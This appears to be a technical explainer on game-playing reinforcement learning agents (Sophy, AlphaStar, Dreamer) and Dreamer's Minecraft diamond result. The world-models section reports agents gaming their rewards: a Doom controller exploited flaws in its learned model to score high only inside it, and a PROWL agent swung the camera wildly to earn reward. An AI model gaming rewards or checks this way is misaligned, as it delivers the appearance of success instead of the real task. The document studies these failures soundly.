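Pure self-play didn't prepare Sophy for human drivers, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than it would. Copies of Sophy never make that mistake, so racing them wouldn't teach it to avoid hitting a car that brakes early. So the team mixed older agents and the game's built-in drivers into training. A retired competitive driver also helped pick important situations to practise, such as overtaking in another car's slipstream.

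In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, the network and the reward, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race, while the humans received one.

Sophy was weaker at strategy. It overtook at the first opportunity even when this let the opponent pass it again on the same straight. This may be partly because its discount factor, 0.9896 at ten decisions a second, gives a horizon of about ten seconds. OpenAI Five's horizon began at a minute and eventually reached 14 minutes, and longer horizons improved its play in tests with a trained version.

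### What people supplied

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Capture the Flag | Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | Typical item purchases | 971,000 replays | None | None |
| Reward | 21 hand-written terms | Match result, plus bonuses for human strategies | 13 game events with evolved weights | Hand-tuned terms for speed, passing and safety |
| Observations | Lists of game data | Lists of units and an overview map | Screen images and game points | Exact data on the track and cars |
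| Opponents in training | Current and older versions | The league | 30 agents | Older agents and built-in drivers |

OpenAI Five also relied on hand-written rules to buy items, upgrade abilities and control the courier that delivers items. AlphaStar made comparable decisions itself, but used human strategies as a guide.

### Were the matches fair?

OpenAI Five supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and the matches excluded items that let one player control several units. Vinyals and colleagues criticised these limits, as well as the hand-written rules and the lack of a restricted camera view. Berner and colleagues responded to the criticism about heroes with an experiment in which training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower. The experiment covered only early training, so it's weak evidence that an agent trained with 80 heroes could have beaten OG.

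Another objection was the agents' speed. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of 250. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and its peak rate was well below human players'. In a test, AlphaStar played worse when the limit was raised, possibly because it focused more on fine control and less on strategy. Wünsch, who co-wrote the paper, said that AlphaStar's control was precise but didn't feel superhuman.

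In Capture the Flag, the agents hit 80% of their shots and fired at a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while humans hit 48% and took 559 milliseconds. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. In Gran Turismo, Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with an added delay of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still beat the best human lap time on the track they tested. Sophy drove alone in this test, so the result doesn't show how much quick reactions helped in traffic.

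Differences in access to the game's information and controls are harder to compensate for. OpenAI Five received all its data at every step, while a person has to click around the map and menus to find the same information. OpenAI said it didn't use screen images because it wanted to study strategy, and because producing them for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. Sophy knew the exact position and speed of cars behind it, which humans have to check in a mirror, but it couldn't change gear manually or adjust the traction control, as human drivers can.

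Sophy's results appeared in *Nature*. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee found the work sound and impressive but doubted that it was important, general or novel enough for the journal.

### Racing from images, and StarCraft since AlphaStar

Later racing agents address the complaint about access. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes an agent that drives from images. To count as superhuman, the agent had to beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human lap times in each scenario. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (April 2025) extended this approach from timed laps to races against other cars.

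*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes newer StarCraft II agents that separate high-level strategy from the control of individual units. It also notes that work has remained focused on one-against-one games, although StarCraft II supports up to 12 players.

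## How does Dreamer learn by predicting what its actions will do?

The agents in the last section practised only in the game. Dreamer also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from its actions, and practises mostly inside that model. Unlike MuZero, which searches its learned model before every move, Dreamer uses its model only for training. During play, its policy network picks each action directly.

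*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them.

### Practising on predicted steps

The idea of learning from predicted outcomes goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a program that alternates between real and hypothetical steps. After a real step, it updates its values and records the result in a model. It then picks other states, uses the model to predict what would follow from an action there, and updates its values in the same way.

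The corridor from the first section shows why this helps. After the first real walk to the exit, cell 3 has an estimate of 0.5 and the other cells still have 0. A hypothetical step right from cell 2 raises cell 2's estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. A hypothetical step right from cell 1 then raises cell 1's estimate to about 0.1. Without a model, cell 1's estimate stayed at 0 until the third walk.

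Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 54 cells. When it took 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, the program generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, it had learned only the last step of the path by the middle of its second trip.

### High scores that existed only in the model

Dyna's model was a table, but Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used neural networks in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They modeled a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and earns a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. Using recordings of random play, they trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and a second to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which the preprint, *World Models* (2018), calls a dream.

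In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random and harder to exploit.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
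| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit inside the model but scored slightly lower in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The score inside the model did not reflect this failure, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy trained in a model tends to reach situations unlike the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their policy could also read the model's internal state, which made flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in this position as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

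### PlaNet and the first two Dreamers

In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), PlaNet, Dreamer's direct predecessor, controlled simulated robots from images. It kept collecting new data as it improved, so its model also learned about the situations its own behaviour led to. At every step, PlaNet tried out many action sequences in its model, refined the best ones and carried out the first action of the resulting plan. It needed about 200 times less interaction than A3C, a model-free method, but it had no policy or value network, so it had to repeat the whole search for each action.

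According to *Dream to Control* (2019), the first Dreamer replaced this search with a policy network that learned from predicted sequences. It worked only for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. DreamerV2 represented each image with categories instead of continuous numbers. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), it was the first agent to reach human-level Atari scores by learning behaviour purely inside a world model, and it scored higher than Rainbow using a single graphics card.

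### The parts of the world model

DreamerV3's model keeps two descriptions of the situation. One, h, is a memory it carries from step to step. The other, z, describes the latest observation using a set of variables, each with a fixed number of possible values (64 in the 200-million-parameter version).

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | The previous h, z and action | The new h |
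| Encoder | h and the actual observation | z |
| Dynamics predictor | h alone | A prediction of z |
| Reward predictor | h and z | The reward |
| Continuation predictor | h and z | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | A reconstruction of the observation |

The dynamics predictor lets the model run without the game. It outputs a probability for each possible value of z, and the program draws one value at random according to those probabilities. If a door leads to a cave half the time and to a forest otherwise, the model can predict a cave in some sequences and a forest in others, instead of a blurred mixture of the two.

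PlaNet's experiments had shown that the model needs both descriptions. A model with only random variables has trouble retaining information over many steps. If it has only a fixed memory, it can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can exploit its errors more easily.

### The three losses

Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, measures errors in the reconstructed observation and in the predicted reward and continuation signal. It trains h and z to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, whether or not that information affects the reward.

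The other two losses compare the encoder's probabilities for z, called q, with the dynamics predictor's probabilities, called p:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the encoder is certain of a value that the predictor gave a 10% probability, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Training treats the part marked sg (stop-gradient) as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder, and the representation loss makes the encoder's output easier to predict. The representation loss has a tenth of the weight, so training closes the gap mostly by adjusting the predictor.

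Without a limit, the encoder could make z perfectly predictable by describing every image the same way, which would be useless. The 1 in both formulas sets this limit, a technique called free bits. When the divergence is below 1, both losses are constant and don't affect the weights, so training concentrates on L_pred.

### Learning from imagined sequences

Dreamer has two more networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. Both take h and z as input instead of the screen image.

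To train the actor and critic, the program starts from a state in its stored experience and runs the model forward for 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues call this imagination. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The program doesn't need the decoder for this, so it doesn't have to draw any images.

Fifteen steps is a short time, about one second in an Atari game. Errors build up over long predictions, so the program stops there and uses the critic's estimate for everything later. It combines predicted rewards and estimates into λ-returns, working backwards from the end of the sequence:

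Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here v is the critic's estimate, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. At the last state, R equals v. Suppose v is 2 there and the step leading to it earns a reward of 1. The return for that step is 1 + 0.997 × 2 = 2.994. If the previous step earns nothing and the critic's estimate for the state between the two steps is 2.4, the previous step's return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.4 + 0.95 × 2.994), or about 2.96.

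The critic learns to predict these returns. If it had estimated 2.5 for the earlier state, the action turned out 0.46 better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to choose that action, as in the policy-gradient update from the last section. With γ at 0.997, the horizon is about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of an Atari game, compared with seven seconds for DQN.

The actor also receives a small bonus for entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For 18 equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 18, or about 2.89, and the bonus is 0.0003 times that, or less than 0.001. The bonus is negligible once some actions clearly lead to more reward than others, but before the agent has found any reward, it keeps the actor from settling on one action.

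The actor trains only on imagined sequences, so the rewards it learns from are the model's predictions. If the reward predictor is wrong about some situation, the actor learns from that error until real experience corrects the predictor. The critic relies less on predicted rewards because it also trains on the actual rewards in stored sequences, with a weight of 0.3.

### One training cycle

With the settings for the full Atari test, the parts work together like this:

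1. The actor plays in 16 copies of the game, and the program stores the images, actions, rewards and model states. The memory holds five million steps.
2. The program draws 16 stored sequences of 64 steps each, taking the newest first and filling the rest of the batch at random.
3. The world model goes through these 1,024 steps, and training adjusts it to reduce the three losses.
4. The program imagines 15 steps onward from the stored states and calculates the λ-returns.
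5. Training moves the critic towards the returns, and makes the actor's better-than-expected actions more likely.
6. The changed actor goes back to the game, where it may reach situations that the model hasn't learned to predict yet.

The program makes one such update after every 32 decisions in the game, so it uses each stored step 32 times on average, compared with about eight for DQN. If every stored step in the batch starts one imagined sequence, each update uses 15,360 imagined steps, or 480 for each real decision.

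### Why the same settings work for different tasks

A reward of 1 is large in one task and tiny in another, and a network that trains well on small numbers can become unstable on large ones. DQN avoided this by clipping its rewards, while Dreamer compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and −1,000 into about −6.9, while 0.1 stays close to 0.1. Dreamer applies it to observations that come as lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint speeds, and reverses it to convert predictions back to the original scale.

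For rewards and returns, which often depend on chance, the network assigns probabilities to a row of fixed values, called bins. Each training target is written as weights on the two nearest bins, which is called two-hot encoding. With bins at 2 and 3, a target of 2.4 has weights of 0.6 and 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The real bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, and they reach almost 500 million in both directions. Training corrects only the probabilities of the bins, so a return of two million doesn't cause a far larger adjustment than a return of two. The critic can also represent an even chance of 0 or 100, which a single number would reduce to the average of 50.

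The actor needs a similar correction, because otherwise the entropy bonus would have much more influence in a game with small scores. The program calculates S, the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and divides the actor's learning signal by it. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. If S is 500, an action that turns out 50 points better than expected counts as 0.1. If S is below 1, the program divides by 1 instead. Otherwise, in a game where the agent has found almost no reward, S might be 0.02, and dividing by it would make random errors in the critic's estimates 50 times larger.

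Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a stronger representation loss for detailed 3D scenes, where much of the image doesn't matter, and a weaker one for simple games, where a few pixels can be crucial. Free bits, combined with the small weight of 0.1, also allow one setting to work for both.

The "fixed settings" still leave some room for choice. In the 2023 preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues had the program reuse each step from 32 to 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark. They also used a smaller network for the simulated robots to save time.

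### Results in eight domains

Besides Minecraft, where it collected diamonds, Dreamer was tested on Atari games with either a large or a small amount of play, randomly generated game levels (ProcGen), 3D mazes and puzzles (DMLab), simulated robots with sensor readings or images as input, and small diagnostic problems (BSuite). The total of more than 150 tasks counts some twice. For example, all 26 games in the two-hour Atari test are also in the full set of 57, and the same 20 robot tasks appear with both kinds of input.

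These are some of the preprint's results. The rival is the strongest specialised method in the comparison that had standard settings.

| Benchmark | Measure | PPO | Rival | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | Median, human = 100% | 180% | MuZero, 693% | 830% |
| Atari, 400,000 frames | Mean, human = 100% | 11% | IRIS, 105% | 125% |
| DMLab, 100 million frames | Mean, capped at 100% per task | 36% | IMPALA, 66% | 71% |
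| BSuite | Mean score | 49% | Boot DQN, 60% | 66% |

In the *Nature* version, Dreamer also beat the best specialised methods on ProcGen and on robot control from images, and equalled them on robot control from sensor readings. Dreamer and PPO each used one set of settings for every task, so comparing them is the fairest test of how well a single configuration works across tasks. They had equal amounts of play but used different amounts of computation. At Dreamer's Atari settings, PPO ran about ten times as fast.

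Dreamer's results against specialists are harder to interpret. MuZero's record of about 2,040% on Atari took 20 billion frames, 100 times as many as in this comparison. In DMLab, Dreamer beat IMPALA even though IMPALA had ten times as much experience, but with 100 times as much experience as Dreamer, IMPALA reached 85%. In the two-hour Atari test, Dreamer's median score was 49%, slightly below the 51% of a rival called TWM.

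EfficientZero scored much higher in that test, with a mean of 190% and a median of 109%. Hafner and colleagues treat it separately because it searches before each move and because it changed the test by restarting levels early, which gives more varied data. These are reasonable objections to a direct comparison, but they don't show that Dreamer would score higher under equal conditions.

Dreamer is weak at exploration. It scored 0.01 out of 1 in BSuite's exploration tests, while Boot DQN scored 0.68. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 1,852 points, far below RND's 8,152, though RND trained on about ten times as many frames. Dreamer has no reward for novelty, and a world model can't predict a reward that the agent has never come across.

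Each run used one Nvidia A100 graphics card, so many laboratories can use the method. An Atari run took 7.7 days. But Dreamer trains a separate agent, with its own world model, for every task, so five runs for each of the 57 games would take about 2,200 days, or six years, on one card.

### What the performance depends on

Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3 one at a time on 14 tasks. Changing how the model balances its dynamics and representation losses, including free bits, hurt performance the most on average, followed by removing return scaling and then the two-hot targets. Each technique was critical for some tasks but made little difference in others, which would be expected if the techniques address different kinds of task.

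"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" also tests what the world model learns from. The researchers trained one version of Dreamer whose description of the situation was not shaped by errors in reconstructing observations, and another whose description was not shaped by errors in predicting rewards and values. Removing the influence of reconstruction errors hurt performance far more. Dreamer therefore learns most of what it knows about its environment by predicting what it will observe, although the reward still determines what the actor learns to do with that knowledge. DQN, by contrast, has to learn everything from the reward.

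In tests on the survival game Crafter and one DMLab task, larger networks reached higher scores with less play, across six sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters. Reusing each stored step more often also helped. Two tasks are too few to show that this holds in general.

### Strong agents with weak models

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues) reproduced DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn in world models. After two hours of play, the reproduced DreamerV3 scored −5.5 in Pong, close to the published −4. The researchers then froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, without further play in the real game. DreamerV3's new policy scored −20.9 in the real game, where −21 means losing every point. Another agent, STORM, fell from 18.7 to −21. DreamerV3's new policy did worse than the original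 agent in 23 of the 26 Atari games.

When a separately trained player controlled the paddle inside DreamerV3's model, the ball sometimes vanished. The model had looked fine with its own policy, which had learned alongside it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may only need to produce plausible variations on recent experience, while new data keeps correcting it, rather than be a reliable simulator. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training. DreamerV3 got worse, which fits the explanation, but one of the other agents didn't, so the explanation can't fully account for the results. They also trained each agent only once.

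These results fit with Ha and Schmidhuber's experience in Doom. Dreamer stays close to real experience by starting each predicted sequence from a stored state, stopping after 15 steps and continually retraining the model. It can therefore learn good behaviour without a model that would be safe to use on its own.

The vanishing ball also suggests a weakness of reconstruction. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. In the preprint's two-hour test, Dreamer scored −4 in Pong and 10 in Breakout, while the best scores from other methods were 19 and 84. After 200 million frames, Dreamer scored 20 and 384, so more experience largely overcomes the problem.

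### Rivals that don't redraw the screen

Several research groups have removed the decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's state to match the encoder's summary of the image instead of the image itself, and discourages parts of the summary from repeating each other. The agent is competitive with DreamerV3 on robot tasks, trains 1.59 times as fast and does substantially better when the important objects are tiny.

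Hauri and Zenke (2026) found in *Dreamer-CDP* that removing reconstruction without replacing it lowered the Crafter score to 3.2%, compared with DreamerV3's published 14.5%. When the model instead learned to predict a summary of the next image, it scored 16.2%, too close to DreamerV3's score to count as a clear improvement. Its total reward was lower than DreamerV3's, 9.8 against 11.7. The two measures can differ because the Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. *MuDreamer* (2024), an earlier version without a decoder, reached only 7.3% in the same comparison. So the model needs to learn from its observations as well as from rewards, but it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel.

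Other work focuses on memory. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent memory may limit the agent on long tasks, and replaces that memory with a transformer. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) also uses a transformer, which predicts a summary of the next observation. It reports better results on DMLab tasks that need memory and navigation, and results that match strong competing methods on robot control.

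Rare events are a problem even for much larger models that generate realistic video. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft. They rewarded an agent for finding action sequences whose results the model predicted badly, then trained the model on those failures. This improved the model's predictions on new tasks more than the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. But when they put too little pressure on the agent to act like a human player, it earned its reward by swinging the camera wildly, which taught the model little of use.

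Dreamer may be easier to adapt to new tasks without starting again than DQN was, because the physics of a world stays the same when the reward changes. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent projects that train one world model on many tasks and get better results than with a separate model for each. Hafner and colleagues had proposed this as a next step, along with learning about the world from internet videos.

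## How did Dreamer collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples?

Dreamer's best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, dig up materials and craft them into tools. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025), Danijar Hafner calls the diamond test an afterthought because the team had built the algorithm without it in mind. With its default settings, DreamerV3 found a diamond in every training run. But people had set rewards for the steps leading to a diamond and made the game easier for an agent to play.

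### From a log to a diamond

Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, where the player may start in a forest, a desert or a swamp. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and only an iron pickaxe can mine them. To get the iron for that pickaxe, the player needs a stone pickaxe, and to get the stone, a wooden one. The table lists the 12 items on this route and the reward for each in MineRL, a series of research competitions.

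| Item | What the player needs | MineRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | 1 |
| Plank | 1 log (makes 4) | 2 |
| Stick | 2 planks (make 4) | 4 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, a crafting table | 8 |
| Cobblestone | A wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks, a crafting table | 32 |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone, a crafting table | 32 |
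| Iron ore | A stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore, a furnace, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks, a crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | An iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

Getting a diamond takes at least three logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore, plus fuel. People with Minecraft experience need 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

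### The MineRL competitions

In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed the diamond task, along with a dataset of over 60 million recorded steps of human play. They wanted methods that use human examples to learn from far less practice. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), no team obtained a diamond in 2019. According to the proposal for the next competition, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), the rewards are so rare and the task so long that an agent needs efficient exploration, human examples or extra rewards along the way.

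*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the third competition, which had two tracks. The research track limited training to eight million steps, about four and a half days of play. It banned reward shaping, and the organisers scrambled the observations and actions so that nobody could write rules for particular items. The best agent averaged 77 points, up from 40 the year before. Collecting everything before iron ore in an episode is worth 99 points.

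The other track allowed almost any technique except changing the game, and it produced the first diamonds in the competition's history. The winning team trained an agent with PPO. They chose 20 useful actions, blocked some when they judged them unhelpful, and designed a more elaborate reward to guide the agent from item to item. After 2.5 billion frames, or about four years of play, the agent collected a diamond in 21 of 100 test episodes. The runners-up wrote most of their agent's behaviour by hand and used learning only for chopping trees. Their agent found a diamond in 10% of episodes.

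### A curriculum over 107 items

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to fetch items on request. The program named one of 107 items, and the agent got a reward of 1 if it obtained that item within five minutes. The researchers counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5% of the time.

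| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random requests, reward only for the requested item | 17 |
| The same, with a bonus for collecting any of the items | 43 |
| The same, with the bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| The same, with requests chosen by the curriculum | 82 |

With the first method, the agent learned to get only items that didn't require mining. The bonus for any item helped, but it also drew the agent away from hard requests, because it could earn more reward by gathering easy items. Dropping the bonus for items the agent could already fetch more than 10% of the time reduced this problem.

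The curriculum picks items whose success rate is changing. For each item, the program keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind. A large gap between them means that the agent is learning or forgetting the item. Before comparing the averages, the program transforms each success rate p:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

A rise from 10% to 20% raises f from 0.5 to 0.69, while a rise from 60% to 70% raises it only from 0.93 to 0.95. The same 10-point gain therefore counts about eight times as much when an item is barely learned.

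Simpler curricula choose tasks with a medium success rate, but this can waste practice on tasks the agent has already mastered. For example, if the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, it can fetch jungle planks in at most about 20% of attempts, however skilled it is. A curriculum based on success rate would keep choosing this task. Choosing tasks based on how much their success rate is changing avoids this problem.

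Tracking declines as well as improvements kept training stable. When the curriculum responded only to improvements, the agent sometimes practised surface items for so long that it almost completely forgot how to get underground ones and had to relearn them.

The 82 items included a few from the diamond group, which the agent learned without human recordings. Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run per method because each took 21 days on 32 graphics cards, but they report that results varied little between runs.

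### Dreamer's version of the task

Hafner and colleagues built their environment on MineRL's software. An episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps. That limit is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second, twice as long as in the 2021 competition.

At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image from the player's viewpoint, the number of each item it is carrying, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. It also receives the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. The agent can use these maximums to identify which rewards it has already collected, so it can learn why only the first log brings a reward.

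The agent chooses one of 25 actions. They cover walking, turning the camera, jumping, attacking (which also breaks blocks), placing items, crafting, smelting and equipping tools. Crafting a pickaxe takes a single action if the materials and a crafting table are at hand, whereas a person has to arrange the materials on a grid with the mouse.

In each episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of the 12 items. It also loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each one recovered. These cancel out, so the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly losing and recovering hearts, as it could by going around the loop in the corridor. Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether the health reward helps.

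Dreamer's developers chose equal rewards to make the total easy to read, but this also changes which behaviour scores best. Suppose one agent always collects the first 11 items but never a diamond, while another collects all 12 items, including the diamond, in half its episodes and only a log in the rest. The second agent scores higher under MineRL's rewards, averaging 786 points to the first agent's 547, but lower under Dreamer's, averaging 6.5 to 11. The MineRL competition's organisers had used steeply rising rewards so that agents close to a diamond would outrank agents that reliably collect early items.

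Some of the changes fixed bugs in the original software. For example, the game used to end as soon as the player broke the diamond ore, often before they had picked up the diamond and received the reward.

### Faster block breaking

The largest change concerns mining. A Minecraft player has to hold down the mouse button to break a block, and releasing it resets the progress. Hafner and colleagues calculate the chance that an untrained agent, choosing among 25 actions at random, would attack for 400 steps in a row:

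(1/25)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶⁰

At 20 steps a second, 400 steps take 20 seconds, but they also say that breaking a block takes only a few seconds. The conclusion holds either way, because attacking for three seconds, or 60 steps, would still have a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁴.

Even if DreamerV3 had learned to hold the button, it would get through 400 steps without releasing it only about 2% of the time, because it makes 1% of its choices completely at random.

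The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few steps, depending on the material. If a block takes three steps, a random agent facing it has a 1 in 15,625 chance of breaking it with its next three actions. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, so the agent can plausibly break such a block by chance.

Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button for hundreds of steps isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. They also argue that the task remained hard, since none of the other algorithms they tested found a diamond. This defence is reasonable, because people find holding a button easy. But the change also saves time on every block, so Dreamer's 30 minutes aren't equivalent to 30 minutes of ordinary play.

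Dreamer's researchers cite Kanitscheider's work as the precedent, but that OpenAI agent had a different aid, a special action that repeated the attack for a set number of steps. The agent didn't have to keep holding the button, but it mined no faster. OpenAI's VPT and Dreamer 4, a later version of Dreamer, craft with the mouse as people do, but both learned from human play. VPT broke blocks at normal speed.

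### A diamond in every run

For the *Nature* article, Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each. Each run took about nine days on one graphics card, with experience collected from 64 copies of the game. They describe 100 million steps as about 100 days of play, but at 20 steps a second it comes to 58 days. That rate matches their project page, where they equate 30 million steps with 17 days.

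All ten agents found at least one diamond. In the 2024 revision of the preprint, Hafner and colleagues also give the average reward per episode:

| Algorithm | Average reward, out of about 12 | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | Yes |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No |
| PPO | 5.1 | No |

Dreamer used its default settings, while the team tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, so tuning didn't give Dreamer an advantage over them. But the comparison covers only 100 million steps. The PPO agent that won the 2021 competition trained on 25 times as many frames, so PPO, which failed here, might still learn the task with more play and more help.

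An average reward of 9.1 means that Dreamer typically got about as far as iron ore. It collected a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. That rate is compatible with success in every run, because an agent with a 0.4% chance per episode has a 98% chance of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 episodes. Diamonds added only about 0.004 to the average reward, so nearly all of Dreamer's two-point lead over IMPALA came from collecting earlier items more reliably.

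Dreamer had improved considerably since the first version of the preprint. In that version, from 2023, Hafner and colleagues reported that 24 of 40 runs found diamonds, in a total of only 50 episodes. The 40 runs contained at least 111,000 episodes, so Dreamer found diamonds in less than 0.05% of them. The researchers listed this inconsistency as a limitation because human experts can usually find a diamond in any world.

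The low success rate may be partly due to Dreamer's limited memory, which *TransDreamerV3* tries to improve. The discount factor may also contribute, since Dreamer's horizon of about 333 steps lasts only 17 seconds in Minecraft. If an agent with an iron pickaxe is 1,000 steps away from a diamond, the diamond's reward is discounted to 0.05, and at 2,000 steps to 0.0025, so the agent has very little incentive to start digging towards it.

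### "Without human data or curricula"

Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer as, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". Its networks started with random weights, and it learned without recordings of human play. It also had no curriculum in the usual sense, since the task was the same in every episode and no program selected easier tasks for it to practise first.

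The 12 rewards still act partly as a curriculum. The people who wrote the list knew how Minecraft's tools depend on one another, and the agent gets each reward for a step in the right direction. Scientific American also credits these intermediate rewards with steering Dreamer towards actions more likely to lead to a diamond. The choice of actions guides the agent too, because Minecraft has more than 350 recipes but the 25 actions let it craft only a small selection chosen for this task. Hafner says in the same article that Dreamer can improve "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do", which is fair if it is taken to mean that people gave Dreamer some guidance but not exact instructions.

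The list doesn't cover where to find trees or iron, or how to survive, so the agent has to work these out. It also rewards only the first log, although the agent needs at least three. According to the 2023 preprint, the agents learned to gather enough for the later steps and, with more training, made fewer items they didn't need. Twelve rewards in up to 36,000 steps is also sparse compared with OpenAI Five's reward, which changed with almost every bit of gold or experience.

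Dreamer's claim to be first is harder to assess. The OpenAI agent had already obtained diamond items without human data, but with a curriculum. The 2021 competition winner is a closer precedent, because Kanervisto and colleagues mention neither human recordings nor a curriculum in their account of its training. It found diamonds in 21% of episodes, with half as much time as Dreamer and without faster block breaking, although its designers gave it more guidance through the reward and the blocked actions. Dreamer's claim is therefore strongest in the narrower form that also appears in the *Nature* article, which specifies that the agent learned from sparse rewards with an algorithm that nobody adapted to Minecraft.

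Outside researchers praised the result. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who had worked on both the OpenAI curriculum and VPT, told Scientific American that it was undoubtedly "a major step forward for the field". Keyon Vafa of Harvard emphasised that a single algorithm performed well across many tasks, which he called notoriously hard. The diamond result is better evidence of that breadth than of skill at Minecraft, because the competition winner was much better at finding diamonds.

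### A reward for the diamond alone

A designer who cared only about diamonds could give a reward of 1 for a diamond and nothing for the other items. But without the intermediate rewards to guide it, Dreamer would almost certainly fail to collect a diamond.

One obstacle is finding the first diamond. Suppose an agent that can reliably get one item on the list has a 10% chance per episode of stumbling on the next. If every item earns a reward, the agent needs about ten episodes to discover each one, plus the time to learn to get it reliably. If only the diamond earns a reward, nothing trains it to get the early items again, and its chance of stumbling on all 12 in one episode is 1 in a trillion. A run of 100 million environment steps fits about 2,800 full-length episodes.

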